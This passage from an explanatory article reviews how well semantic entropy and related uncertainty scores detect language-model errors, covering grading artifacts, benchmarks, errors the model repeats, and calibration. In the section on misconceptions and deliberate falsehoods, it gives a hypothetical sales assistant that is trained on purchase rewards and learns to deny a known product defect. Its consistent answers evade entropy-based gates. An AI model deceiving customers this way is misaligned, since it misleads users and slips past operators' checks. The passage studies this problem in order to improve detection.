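Suppose again that a model gets 25 of 100 questions wrong, and that the score has an AUROC of 0.79. A gate that stops 20 of the wrong answers also withholds about 29 of the 75 right ones. The user gets 51 answers, 5 of them wrong, so the accepted-error rate falls from 25% to about 10%, but about half the questions go unanswered. A gate that withholds only 10% of the right answers releases about 81 answers, of which 14 (17%) are wrong. This could be good enough for deciding when to run a database search, but it is a poor basis for releasing medical advice without further checks.

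Semantic entropy doesn't follow smooth curves like these, because many answers score zero, the lowest possible value. No threshold can separate a right answer from a wrong one if both score zero.

### How the marking changes the result

Every AUROC depends on someone or something deciding which answers are wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines ROUGE-L, a common automatic method that compares an answer with a reference answer by the same kind of word overlap as the lexical score described earlier. If an answer of n words contains the whole reference of m words, its score is

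ROUGE-L = 2m / (m + n)

Answers that score below 0.3 count as wrong. One of the questions that Farquhar and colleagues use as an illustration asks which European country has fado as its national music, and the reference answer is "Portugal". The answer "Portugal" scores 1. The answer "Fado is the national music of Portugal" scores 2/8, or 0.25, and counts as wrong. With a one-word reference, any answer of more than five words fails, however accurate it is. (Farquhar and colleagues checked their own automatic marking against human ratings, so this flaw doesn't carry over directly to their 0.790.)

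*The Illusion of Progress* compares ROUGE with a judge, GPT-4o-mini, a language model that decides whether an answer agrees with the reference in meaning. Three people also marked 200 answers. They agreed with 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" marks and 74% of the judge's, so the judge also made many mistakes. The 200 answers were a balanced selection of cases in which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on a random sample.

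The main experiment applied both kinds of marking to answers from two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The table gives the average AUROC of four scores. EigenScore measures how much the model's activations vary across samples.

| Score | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
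| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

With Mistral, all of the scores look worse under the judge. With Llama, some look slightly better. The largest fall was for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower figure, but relative to the original value the drop is 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because an AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Perplexity's advantage over chance fell by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

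Semantic entropy had the highest average of the six scores tested for both models when the judge graded the answers, although its averages of 0.712 and 0.760 were below the 0.790 in the 2024 study. With ROUGE grading, other scores had higher averages for both models.

When the prompt included five example questions with answers in the expected format, the AUROC of length-normalised entropy with Llama rose from 0.617 to 0.759 under the judge, while that of semantic entropy rose only from 0.760 to 0.773. Changing the format of the answers can therefore make as much difference as switching to another score.

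### Answer length as a rival

ROUGE tends to mark long answers as wrong, and several of the scores also rise with length, so the two can agree regardless of whether the answers are true. *The Illusion of Progress* describes an experiment that repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without changing any facts. On NQ-Open, the AUROC under ROUGE rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

Length also helps identify wrong answers when the judge grades them, because wrong answers tended to be longer. The paper suggests that models add detail to keep a false answer coherent, and that one error leads to others. The difference may also arise because the paper counts refusals as wrong, and a refusal with an apology is longer than an answer that only gives a name or a date.

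Using the prompts with five examples, the paper tests three scores based only on length: the length of one answer, the average length of ten samples, and how much the lengths of the samples vary. For both models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC about 0.02 higher than the best length score. With Llama, it had 0.773, against 0.751 for the variation in length. With Mistral, it had 0.732, against 0.713 for the average length. The paper's introduction says length can "rival or exceed" detectors like semantic entropy, which is true on some question sets.

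An operator also wouldn't know in advance which length score to use. Variation in length was the best of the three with Llama and the worst with Mistral, where it reached only 0.610. Average length was more stable, at 0.721 and 0.713, but it still needs ten samples, so it saves only the entailment checks. The length of a single answer takes no extra computation and reached 0.671 and 0.693, close to what naive entropy and P(True) achieved in the 2024 study with other models and questions. Any new score should have to beat single-answer length.

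In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues controlled for answer length in a related test based on a single answer. They averaged the negative log-likelihood over tokens instead of adding it up, because harder programming problems need longer answers.

### Broader tests in 2026

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detection methods on 17 datasets that cover summaries, mathematics, science problems, code and other tasks as well as short factual questions. All the methods score the same answers, and those that need several samples use the same five. GPT-4o-mini marks the answers, and the benchmark leaves out cases where the model declined to answer. The main tests use four open-weight models: Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion.

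The table shows the AUROC of seven scores for Qwen3-14B, the largest of the four models. In self-evaluation, which is similar to P(True), the model grades its own answer as true or false.

| Score | Questions | Summaries | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
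| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

No score works well on every task, and all of them are weak on summaries. The ranking also changes from model to model. Of these seven scores, self-evaluation had the highest average across all datasets for Qwen3-8B, at 0.718, but for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model it averaged 0.672, behind word overlap at 0.692. Some classifiers trained on the model's activations did better than all seven scores.

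Semantic entropy does much worse here than in the 2024 study. Across all datasets, it averaged 0.588 for Qwen3-8B, the lowest of the nine methods that don't use activations, and 0.621 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the second-lowest. The type of question explains part of the gap. On TriviaQA alone, semantic entropy scored 0.715 with Qwen3-8B and 0.791 with the Llama model, in line with the earlier results.

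The implementation probably explains some of the rest. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.503 with the small Llama model, while SelfCheckGPT had 0.826 with the same five samples and entailment model. So the samples contained information about which answers were wrong that this version of semantic entropy did not capture. This may be because worked solutions rarely entail each other in both directions, even when they reach the same result.

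Another possible reason is that Li and colleagues weight each sample in OpenHalDet by its likelihood. If they use the likelihood of the whole text, two long solutions can easily differ by 10 nats in log-likelihood, which gives the likelier one about 22,000 times the weight of the other. The entropy would then be close to zero whether or not the solutions agree. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by dividing the log-likelihood by length. They also used ten samples and a different entailment model, so the OpenHalDet results are better evidence about OpenHalDet's implementation than about semantic entropy in general.

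Some of the benchmark's figures also depend on very few answers. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, the AUROC values are consistent with only 64 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Two right answers and 32 wrong ones would produce that many. Self-evaluation scored 0.969 there, and that result counts as much towards its average as results from much larger sets.

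HalluScan, Cherif's benchmark, is smaller. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each answered 50 questions from each of three sets, and six methods scored the 600 answers. Across all the answers, self-evaluation had the highest AUROC, at 0.688, followed by self-consistency at 0.638. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.527.

Even the AUROC of 0.527 overstates how well semantic entropy picked out wrong answers. Semantic entropy was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so Cherif reversed the score before comparing it with the others. Without the reversal, the AUROC is 0.473. An operator would only know to reverse the score after testing it on marked answers from the same model. Cherif attributes the higher entropy of right answers to small models settling on a common misconception when they are wrong and giving varied answers when they are right. One of the sets, TruthfulQA,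 is made up of questions that many people get wrong because of such misconceptions, and the models got 93% of them wrong.

The ranking of the top two methods, self-consistency and self-evaluation, is also uncertain. Self-consistency has the higher average AUROC, 0.686 to 0.627, when every combination of model and question set counts equally. Much of that lead comes from its AUROC of 0.932 on multiple-choice science questions, where only 5 of 200 answers were wrong. Cherif found no statistically significant difference between the two methods.

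Self-evaluation ranks highly in both benchmarks, but the two results don't confirm each other because the name refers to different methods. In OpenHalDet it is a true-or-false judgement, whereas in HalluScan the model rates each of its claims from 1 to 10. The HalluScan method is closer to stated confidence, which is one of the weaker methods in OpenHalDet.

### Which models the evidence covers

The average AUROC for semantic entropy falls from 0.790 in 2024 to about 0.5 in HalluScan. This isn't a trend over time, because the later benchmarks used smaller models, half as many samples, other entailment models and a wider range of tasks. It is reasonable to expect an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.8 for short factual answers, but the evidence for summaries, code and long solutions is much less encouraging.

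Most of this evidence comes from small open-weight models. Farquhar and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters and used GPT-4 for the biographies, and Li and colleagues ran selected tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. None of the five studies tested a current commercial reasoning model. The figures may not carry over to such models, because *When Thinking Hurts*, mentioned earlier, reported an AUROC of only 0.492 for the entropy of a reasoning model's final answer.

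The studies also disagree about what happens as models improve. In 2024 tests, semantic entropy picked out wrong answers about equally well for models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. In 2022 tests on programming problems, entropy over wordings became less reliable as models got larger. Better models also make fewer mistakes on the standard question sets, and the remaining mistakes may differ in kind.

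An operator can measure the AUROC for a specific model and task, but measuring it gets harder as the model gets better. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 marked answers contain only about 50 errors. A measured AUROC of 0.79 would then have a standard error of about 0.04, so the true value could plausibly be from 0.71 to 0.87.

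## Which errors pass the gate, and which good answers does it stop?

An AUROC averages over all the wrong answers in a test, so it doesn't show how they differ. Some wrong answers change each time the model answers the question, and scores based on agreement catch most of these. Others are the same every time, so they get the same score as a right answer that never changes. A gate also stops some good answers, because good answers to some questions differ from each other.

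### Errors that change and errors that repeat

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is how widely the single answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the error-incoherence. Over a set of questions, it is

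Error-incoherence = Σ Variance / Σ Error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means all its errors are inconsistent.

The paper uses several versions of this split and reports that they give similar results. The version based on squared differences is easy to work out by hand. It represents each answer to a multiple-choice question, including the right answer, as a list with 1 for that option and 0 for the others. An answer's error is the sum of the squared differences between its list and the right answer's list, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Bias² is the same sum for the average of the model's lists. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's individual lists and their average.

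| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, one wrong answer 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Right half the time, one wrong answer half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Right 10% of the time, one wrong answer 90% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| The same wrong answer every time | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that is right 90% of the time and one that is wrong 90% of the time have the same variance and the same entropy. Neither measure depends on which answer is right; variance here is one minus the sum of each answer's squared share. Bias does depend on which answer is right, so it can't be computed without knowing that answer.

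If ten samples all give the same wrong answer, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, so a threshold strict enough to stop this answer would stop every answer. More samples don't help, and neither does releasing the majority answer. Hägele and colleagues took 320 samples per question from OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same.

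### Do longer tasks make errors easier to catch?

The main experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI* tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open-weight Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, with at least 30 samples per question. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about their own attitudes to AI safety. On the multiple-choice questions, the commercial models gave a probability for each option, so their answers could show uncertainty.

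For the software tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests each attempted fix passed. Suppose every attempt fails two of ten tests. If the same two fail every time, all of the error is bias. If a random two fail each time, each test passes 80% of the time, so bias² is 0.04, the variance is 0.16, and the error-incoherence is 0.8.

In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Part of the reason is that models reason longer about harder questions. But even among samples for the same question, the half with longer reasoning or more actions had substantially higher error-incoherence, with little difference in accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors were less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

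If variance makes up a larger share of the error on long tasks, a gate that uses resampling can detect a larger share of that error. But the part it can't detect, the bias, can still grow. Suppose the error rises from 0.1 on short tasks to 0.5 on long ones, and error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The bias part then doubles from 0.05 to 0.10.

A gate that repeats one fixed prompt would also measure less variance than the paper did, because the paper's 30 samples for the multiple-choice questions included three from each of ten prompts, which had different worked examples. On those questions, the longer half of the samples was about as accurate as the shorter half, so more variance did not come with many more mistakes. A gate could therefore withhold more of the long answers and gain little accuracy.

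Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks all had clear targets, and they believe the training objectives matched those targets. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. Their findings are therefore little reassurance about consistent errors that training introduces.

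### How common are repeated errors?

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that models repeat when asked the same question again. They generated one answer at temperature zero and 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 meant the same. They tested nine open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and school science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

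The next test used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and scored the two kinds of error separately, each against the same number of right answers.

| Score | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

The result for semantic entropy is largely due to how Tan and colleagues defined these errors. They selected wrong answers that agreed with each other, and right answers sometimes disagree, so the wrong answers can easily have lower entropy. The drop in the other two scores is more informative because neither measures agreement directly. Some of these errors might have varied at a temperature of 1, which Farquhar and colleagues use.

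The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on repeated ones. If a fifth of the errors are repeated, the overall AUROC is 0.79. If half are, it is about 0.67. The overall AUROC can therefore fall when the model improves, because the model has stopped making the inconsistent errors that the score could catch.

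### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Two studies with overlapping teams looked for confident errors that could not be explained by gaps or mistakes in what a model had learned, because the model had shown it could give the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put the same questions in different frames. In one frame, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, a weak student tries to pass a test. The model then got some of the questions wrong.

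The study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, the threshold was the one that made the fewest mistakes on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were on the certain side of the threshold. Many right answers were on the uncertain side, even though the model had the relevant knowledge.

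The frames in that study are rather artificial, so *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with ordinary requests, which human raters judged neutral. A model counted as knowing an answer if it answered correctly in all six attempts with a plain prompt. Even a harmless instruction could change the result. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters normally named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it named the Arctic fox.

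With the ordinary requests, between 9% and 43% of the errors made despite knowledge were highly certain, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. By semantic entropy alone, the figure for the models trained to follow instructions was 15% to 31%. A version of Gemma with 27 billion parameters was at least as certain of its errors as the one with 9 billion. (Training to follow instructions also made models more certain of their errors.)

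These percentages cover only wrong answers to questions the model knew how to answer. On TriviaQA, the Llama model knew the answers to 66% of the questions, and the ordinary requests made it fail on about 5% of those, or 3.4% of all questions. Confident errors of this kind would then occur on between 0.3% and 1.5% of all questions. The model failed all six attempts on another 31% of the questions. It was probably certain of some of those wrong answers too, but the study doesn't count them. The 9% to 43% is therefore good evidence that a model can be confidently wrong about something it knows, but it is not an estimate of how many errors pass a gate.

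Simhi and colleagues also tested whether high-certainty errors were just noise around the threshold. They asked the same questions in different ways and measured the overlap between the resulting sets of high-certainty errors, meaning the number of errors found in both sets divided by the number found in either. On real Google queries, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, the overlap was 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for equally large random samples of errors. So high-certainty errors tend to recur on the same questions, but most of them still depend on how someone asks.

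### Misconceptions and deliberate falsehoods

If a false belief is common in the training data, the model can repeat it in every sample and with every wording, as the small models in Cherif's benchmark may have done.

A model can also learn to say something false. Suppose a company trains a sales assistant by rewarding it when customers buy, and the assistant learns to answer every question about a known defect with "There are no reported problems." The answer is short and fluent. Because it is the same each time, all of the error is bias, even if the model's activations contain the correct information. The more reliably training produces the false answer, the lower its entropy.

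Farquhar and colleagues exclude both kinds of error from their claims for semantic entropy. They think these errors have different causes from confabulations, despite similar symptoms, and that developers need to handle them separately. An operator who describes a semantic entropy gate as protection against deception claims more for the method than its inventors do.

### Questions with several right answers

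Suppose a user asks for an example of a desert animal, and a model gives each of eight correct answers a probability of one eighth. The semantic entropy is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. It would be the same if all eight answers were wrong, because N equally likely answers always have an entropy of ln N.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how much this matters using 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out information needed to answer it, so only a request for clarification counts as right. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked and corrected them all. Five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4.1, answered them, and GPT-5 marked the answers.

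The study compares 16 scores by their prediction–rejection ratio. To compute it, one ranks the answers by score, withholds up to 75% of them, starting with the most suspect, and tracks the quality of the rest. The ratio is the improvement over withholding at random divided by the improvement from a perfect ranking, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows averages over the five models.

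| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 | 0.372 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 scores did worse when a question had several right answers. The models were about equally accurate on both kinds of question, so difficulty doesn't explain the drop. The performance of stated confidence fell most on average. It collapsed for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but stayed competitive for GPT-4.1. Most standard benchmarks have one reference answer per question, so a threshold tuned on them would probably stop more correct answers to questions like "Name one".

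Open-ended writing is an extreme case. If someone asks a good model ten times to name a new café, it may suggest ten different names. Each name is its own cluster, so the entropy is at its maximum and a gate would withhold them all, even though there is no wrong answer to catch and variety is part of what the user wants. Goloburda and colleagues did not test creative writing and warn that uncertainty may behave differently there. Operators have no good reason to apply the gate to such tasks until someone shows that a score predicts quality on them.

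### Answers that are compatible but not equivalent

False alarms also occur when the model gives the same right answer at different levels of detail, as in the earlier BSkyB example, where "1998" and "1 October 1998" fell into separate clusters. If four of ten answers gave the year and six the date, the semantic entropy would be 0.67 nats, almost as high as for an even split between two contradictory answers. Farquhar and colleagues note that naive entropy got this question right, because most of the sampled answers had the same wording.

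*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes how semantic entropy treats answers that differ only in precision as competing answers. For example, it counts "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" as different answers, even though the first implies the second. The paper proposes mapping the logical relations between answers so that a more precise version of an answer doesn't count as disagreement.

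A simpler rule would merge two answers whenever one entails the other, which would remove some false alarms but let some confabulations through. For example, "in 1905" and "in the 1920s" both entail "in the early 20th century". If the vague answer comes first, the program puts all three in one cluster, and the entropy is zero even though two of the answers contradict each other.

### Ambiguous questions

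Ambiguous questions do not always raise entropy, because a model may answer only one of the possible meanings. Goloburda and colleagues found that their models usually settled on one reading and almost never asked for clarification. In the results they show for a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, answers to ambiguous questions had lower uncertainty scores than wrong answers to clear ones, so a gate tuned on clear questions would release many of the answers to ambiguous ones.

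Suppose a user asks "Who won the championship in 2024?", meaning the chess championship. If all ten samples name the same football team, the entropy is zero, and the answer passes although it is useless to this user. If the samples name winners in five different sports, the entropy is high even though each answer is right for its own sport. In both cases the best response is to ask which championship the user means, but the entropy score doesn't indicate this.

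Goloburda and colleagues created ambiguity by removing essential information, which may exaggerate the problem compared with everyday questions. However, they cite supporting work by Tomov and others, in which uncertainty scores fell to nearly random performance on questions with inherently uncertain answers.

Two other papers try to measure ambiguity separately. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that answers can be a misleading sign of ambiguity because they also depend on the model's knowledge. Its method generates possible interpretations of the question and measures the uncertainty among those, without producing answers. A system could then ask the user for the missing detail before sampling ten answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that information about ambiguity helps predict errors from uncertainty scores.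 But the models it trains for this need questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, and it tests only English text.

### Can raw logits separate unanimous answers?

One reply to the problem of repeated errors is that unanimous answers may still differ in ways that entropy ignores. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each token a raw number called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

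P(token) = e^z / Σ e^z, summed over the vocabulary

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. With only two tokens, logits of 10 and 5 give 99.3% and 0.7%, and so do logits of 20 and 15. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that converting logits to probabilities discards useful information, because logits tend to be higher for inputs that resemble the training data.

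Their method samples and clusters answers as semantic entropy does, but then computes

U = −(1/n) Σ (mean token logit), over the answers in the cluster

where n is the total number of samples. Higher logits give a lower U, which means less uncertainty. Two questions with unanimous answers can therefore get different scores, although both have a semantic entropy of zero.

Ma and colleagues tested semantic entropy and Semantic Energy on Qwen3-8B and an ERNIE model with 21 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and a set of Chinese factual questions. Among questions whose sampled answers all agreed, between 14% and 44% of the answers were wrong. Semantic entropy gives all of these questions the same score, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. Semantic Energy reached 0.59 to 0.67. Over all questions, its AUROC was about 0.03 to 0.06 higher than that of semantic entropy.

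The improvement is small in practice. The 44% error rate and the AUROC of 0.67 both come from Qwen3-8B on the Chinese questions. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a gate that withholds 10% of the right answers would stop about 25% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 unanimous answers, it would release 50 right ones and 33 wrong ones, which would lower the error rate among released answers from 44% to 40%.

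The study also compares Semantic Energy only with semantic entropy, which can't work on these questions. Simpler scores might do about as well. In the test by Tan and colleagues, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on repeated errors, though with other models and mostly other questions. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the usual training objective doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits, so the level carries information only as a side effect of how developers initialise and regularise the network. Customers of commercial models can't normally use the method, because even where an API returns log-probabilities, softmax has already removed the level.

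### What related questions can reveal

Logical checks can catch errors that resampling misses, because they compare a model's answers to different questions instead of repeating one. Suppose a bridge opened in 1934, but a model answers 1932 in all ten samples. When asked for the year of the bridge's 50th anniversary, it answers 1984, also in all ten. The entropy is zero for both questions, but a program that compares the answers would find that they can't both be right, because 1932 plus 50 is 1982.

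The check fails if the model calculates the anniversary from its own wrong date and answers 1982, because the two false answers then agree. Logical checks therefore work best on isolated errors that conflict with other things the model gets right, and worst on widespread misconceptions or well-rehearsed falsehoods, where the related answers may all be consistent with the same error. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that questions about counterfactual scenarios could serve as a kind of cross-examination, but they did not test this.

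*HACK* gives indirect evidence for the simplest form of the idea, asking the same question in other words. The model had answered each of those questions correctly six times with a plain prompt, so comparing its answers to the plain and reframed prompts would have exposed every error it made with certainty in that group. But this follows from how Simhi and colleagues selected the questions. For the 31% of TriviaQA questions that the Llama model never got right, a plain prompt would have produced another wrong answer, which might or might not have matched the first.

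A second model can help catch errors that the first makes consistently. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors and found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Comparing the two models' answers could have revealed a conflict in many of the other cases. It would also raise false alarms whenever only the second model was wrong, and it would miss any misconception that both had learned from similar training data.

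## Do the scores match real error rates, and what does training do to them?

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but calibration also depends on their values. Suppose a model's confidence in three answers is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and only the third answer is wrong. Halving the scores to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.20 keeps their order, so the AUROC is still 1, and a gate with a halved threshold releases the same answers. But if answers scored 0.9 were right 90% of the time, their new score of 0.45 is only half their actual accuracy.

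An operator who sets the threshold using graded answers only needs scores that generally rank right answers above wrong ones. Calibration matters when someone treats the score as the actual chance of being right, for example in a rule that releases everything above 95%. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5's answers were right only 55% of the time.

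### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups by confidence, often called bins, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Here is an example with 100 answers in three groups.

| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution |
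|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Low | 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.125, so the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on average. The model is overconfident in the top two groups and underconfident in the lowest. Overconfidence is the main risk for a gate that releases high-confidence answers, but the ECE doesn't separate it from underconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a positive calibration error, which counts only the overconfident groups. Here it is 0.105.

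The ECE depends on how answers are grouped, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a group can cancel out. If answers with a confidence of 0.6 are right 80% of the time and an equal number with a confidence of 0.8 are right 60% of the time, a group containing both has an average confidence of 0.7 and 70% of its answers are right, so it shows no gap. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of answers, while other studies use groups that span equal ranges of confidence, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

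Small samples also inflate the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model is 80% confident in every answer and each group has only ten answers, chance produces an average gap of about 0.10 between confidence and accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues also point out that the ECE can fall just because the model gets more accurate. A model that is always 98% confident has an ECE of 0.38 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.08 when it is right 90% of the time, although in both cases its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

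### Turning entropy into a probability

Raw entropies are not probabilities, since they can exceed 1. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) tests thresholds from 0.25 to 2.25 nats, with ten samples per question.

Dividing the entropy of ten sampled answers by its maximum, ln 10, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1, but this score isn't the probability that an answer is right. If the ten samples split evenly between two contradictory answers, the entropy is 0.69 and the score is 0.70, but an answer picked at random from the two will be right at most half the time.

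Isotonic regression uses marked answers to convert entropy into a probability of being right, assuming only that this probability never rises as entropy rises. For example, unanimous answers might be right 85% of the time in a test, answers with a 9–1 split 70%, those with an 8–2 split 74%, and those with a 5–5 split 40%. The rise from 70% to 74% breaks the assumption, so the method merges those two groups and, if they are equally large, assigns both 72%. The result is a step function that gives a probability for each entropy value. Because the method estimates each step separately, it can fit noise when there are few marked answers.

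Temperature scaling is simpler but needs the model's logits or log-probabilities. It divides each logit z by one number T before computing the probabilities:

P(option) = e^(z/T) / Σ e^(z/T)

With logits of 4 and 0, the model gives the top option a probability of 98%. Dividing the logits by T = 2.5 lowers this to 83%. The operator picks the T that best fits the marked answers. The formula is the same as for sampling temperature, but here it changes only the reported confidence, and the top option stays the same.

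Neither method can separate answers that have the same score. In the tests of Semantic Energy described earlier, between 14% and 44% of unanimous answers were wrong, so a calibrated confidence for a unanimous answer would have been between 56% and 86%. A gate that required 95% would have released no answers. Those confidences would have been accurate for those tests, but they don't help an operator who wants a lower error rate and still needs answers. A conversion fitted to one set of questions can also fail on another, as the section on changing inputs discusses.

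### What pretraining does

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Training minimises a loss equal to −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This loss favours calibration. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 0.7 on questions where that option is right only 60% of the time, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673, so training pushes it towards 0.6.

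Kadavath and colleagues found that their pretrained models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests, and that larger models were generally better calibrated. This calibration depended on labeling the options with letters, so that each answer was a single token. Replacing an option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing it.

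Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested calibration for the kind of agreement that a coherence gate measures. They sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 evaluations on trivia and maths questions, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Pretrained models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, largely regardless of size.

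Their explanation is that a model can adjust its confidence only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give. They tested this on grade-school maths problems by training small add-ons to make that prediction. The models whose add-ons predicted best were also the best calibrated.

A well-calibrated pretrained model can still be unreliable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a calibrated pretrained model must make errors on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no learnable pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would not match the distribution of its training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must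 Hallucinate* (2023) likewise describes later training as reducing hallucinations but making calibration worse. Some loss of calibration may therefore be acceptable if it comes with fewer false statements.

### What preference training does

Developers usually train a pretrained model further to produce answers that people rate highly. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining but clearly less so after reinforcement learning.

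Nakkiran and colleagues found the same for agreement between samples. Models trained to follow instructions were often overconfident, so an answer given by 90% of the samples was right less than 90% of the time. Among three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the pretrained version and the one trained on example answers were better calibrated than the one given additional preference training. This fits their explanation, because training on example answers uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, while preference training doesn't.

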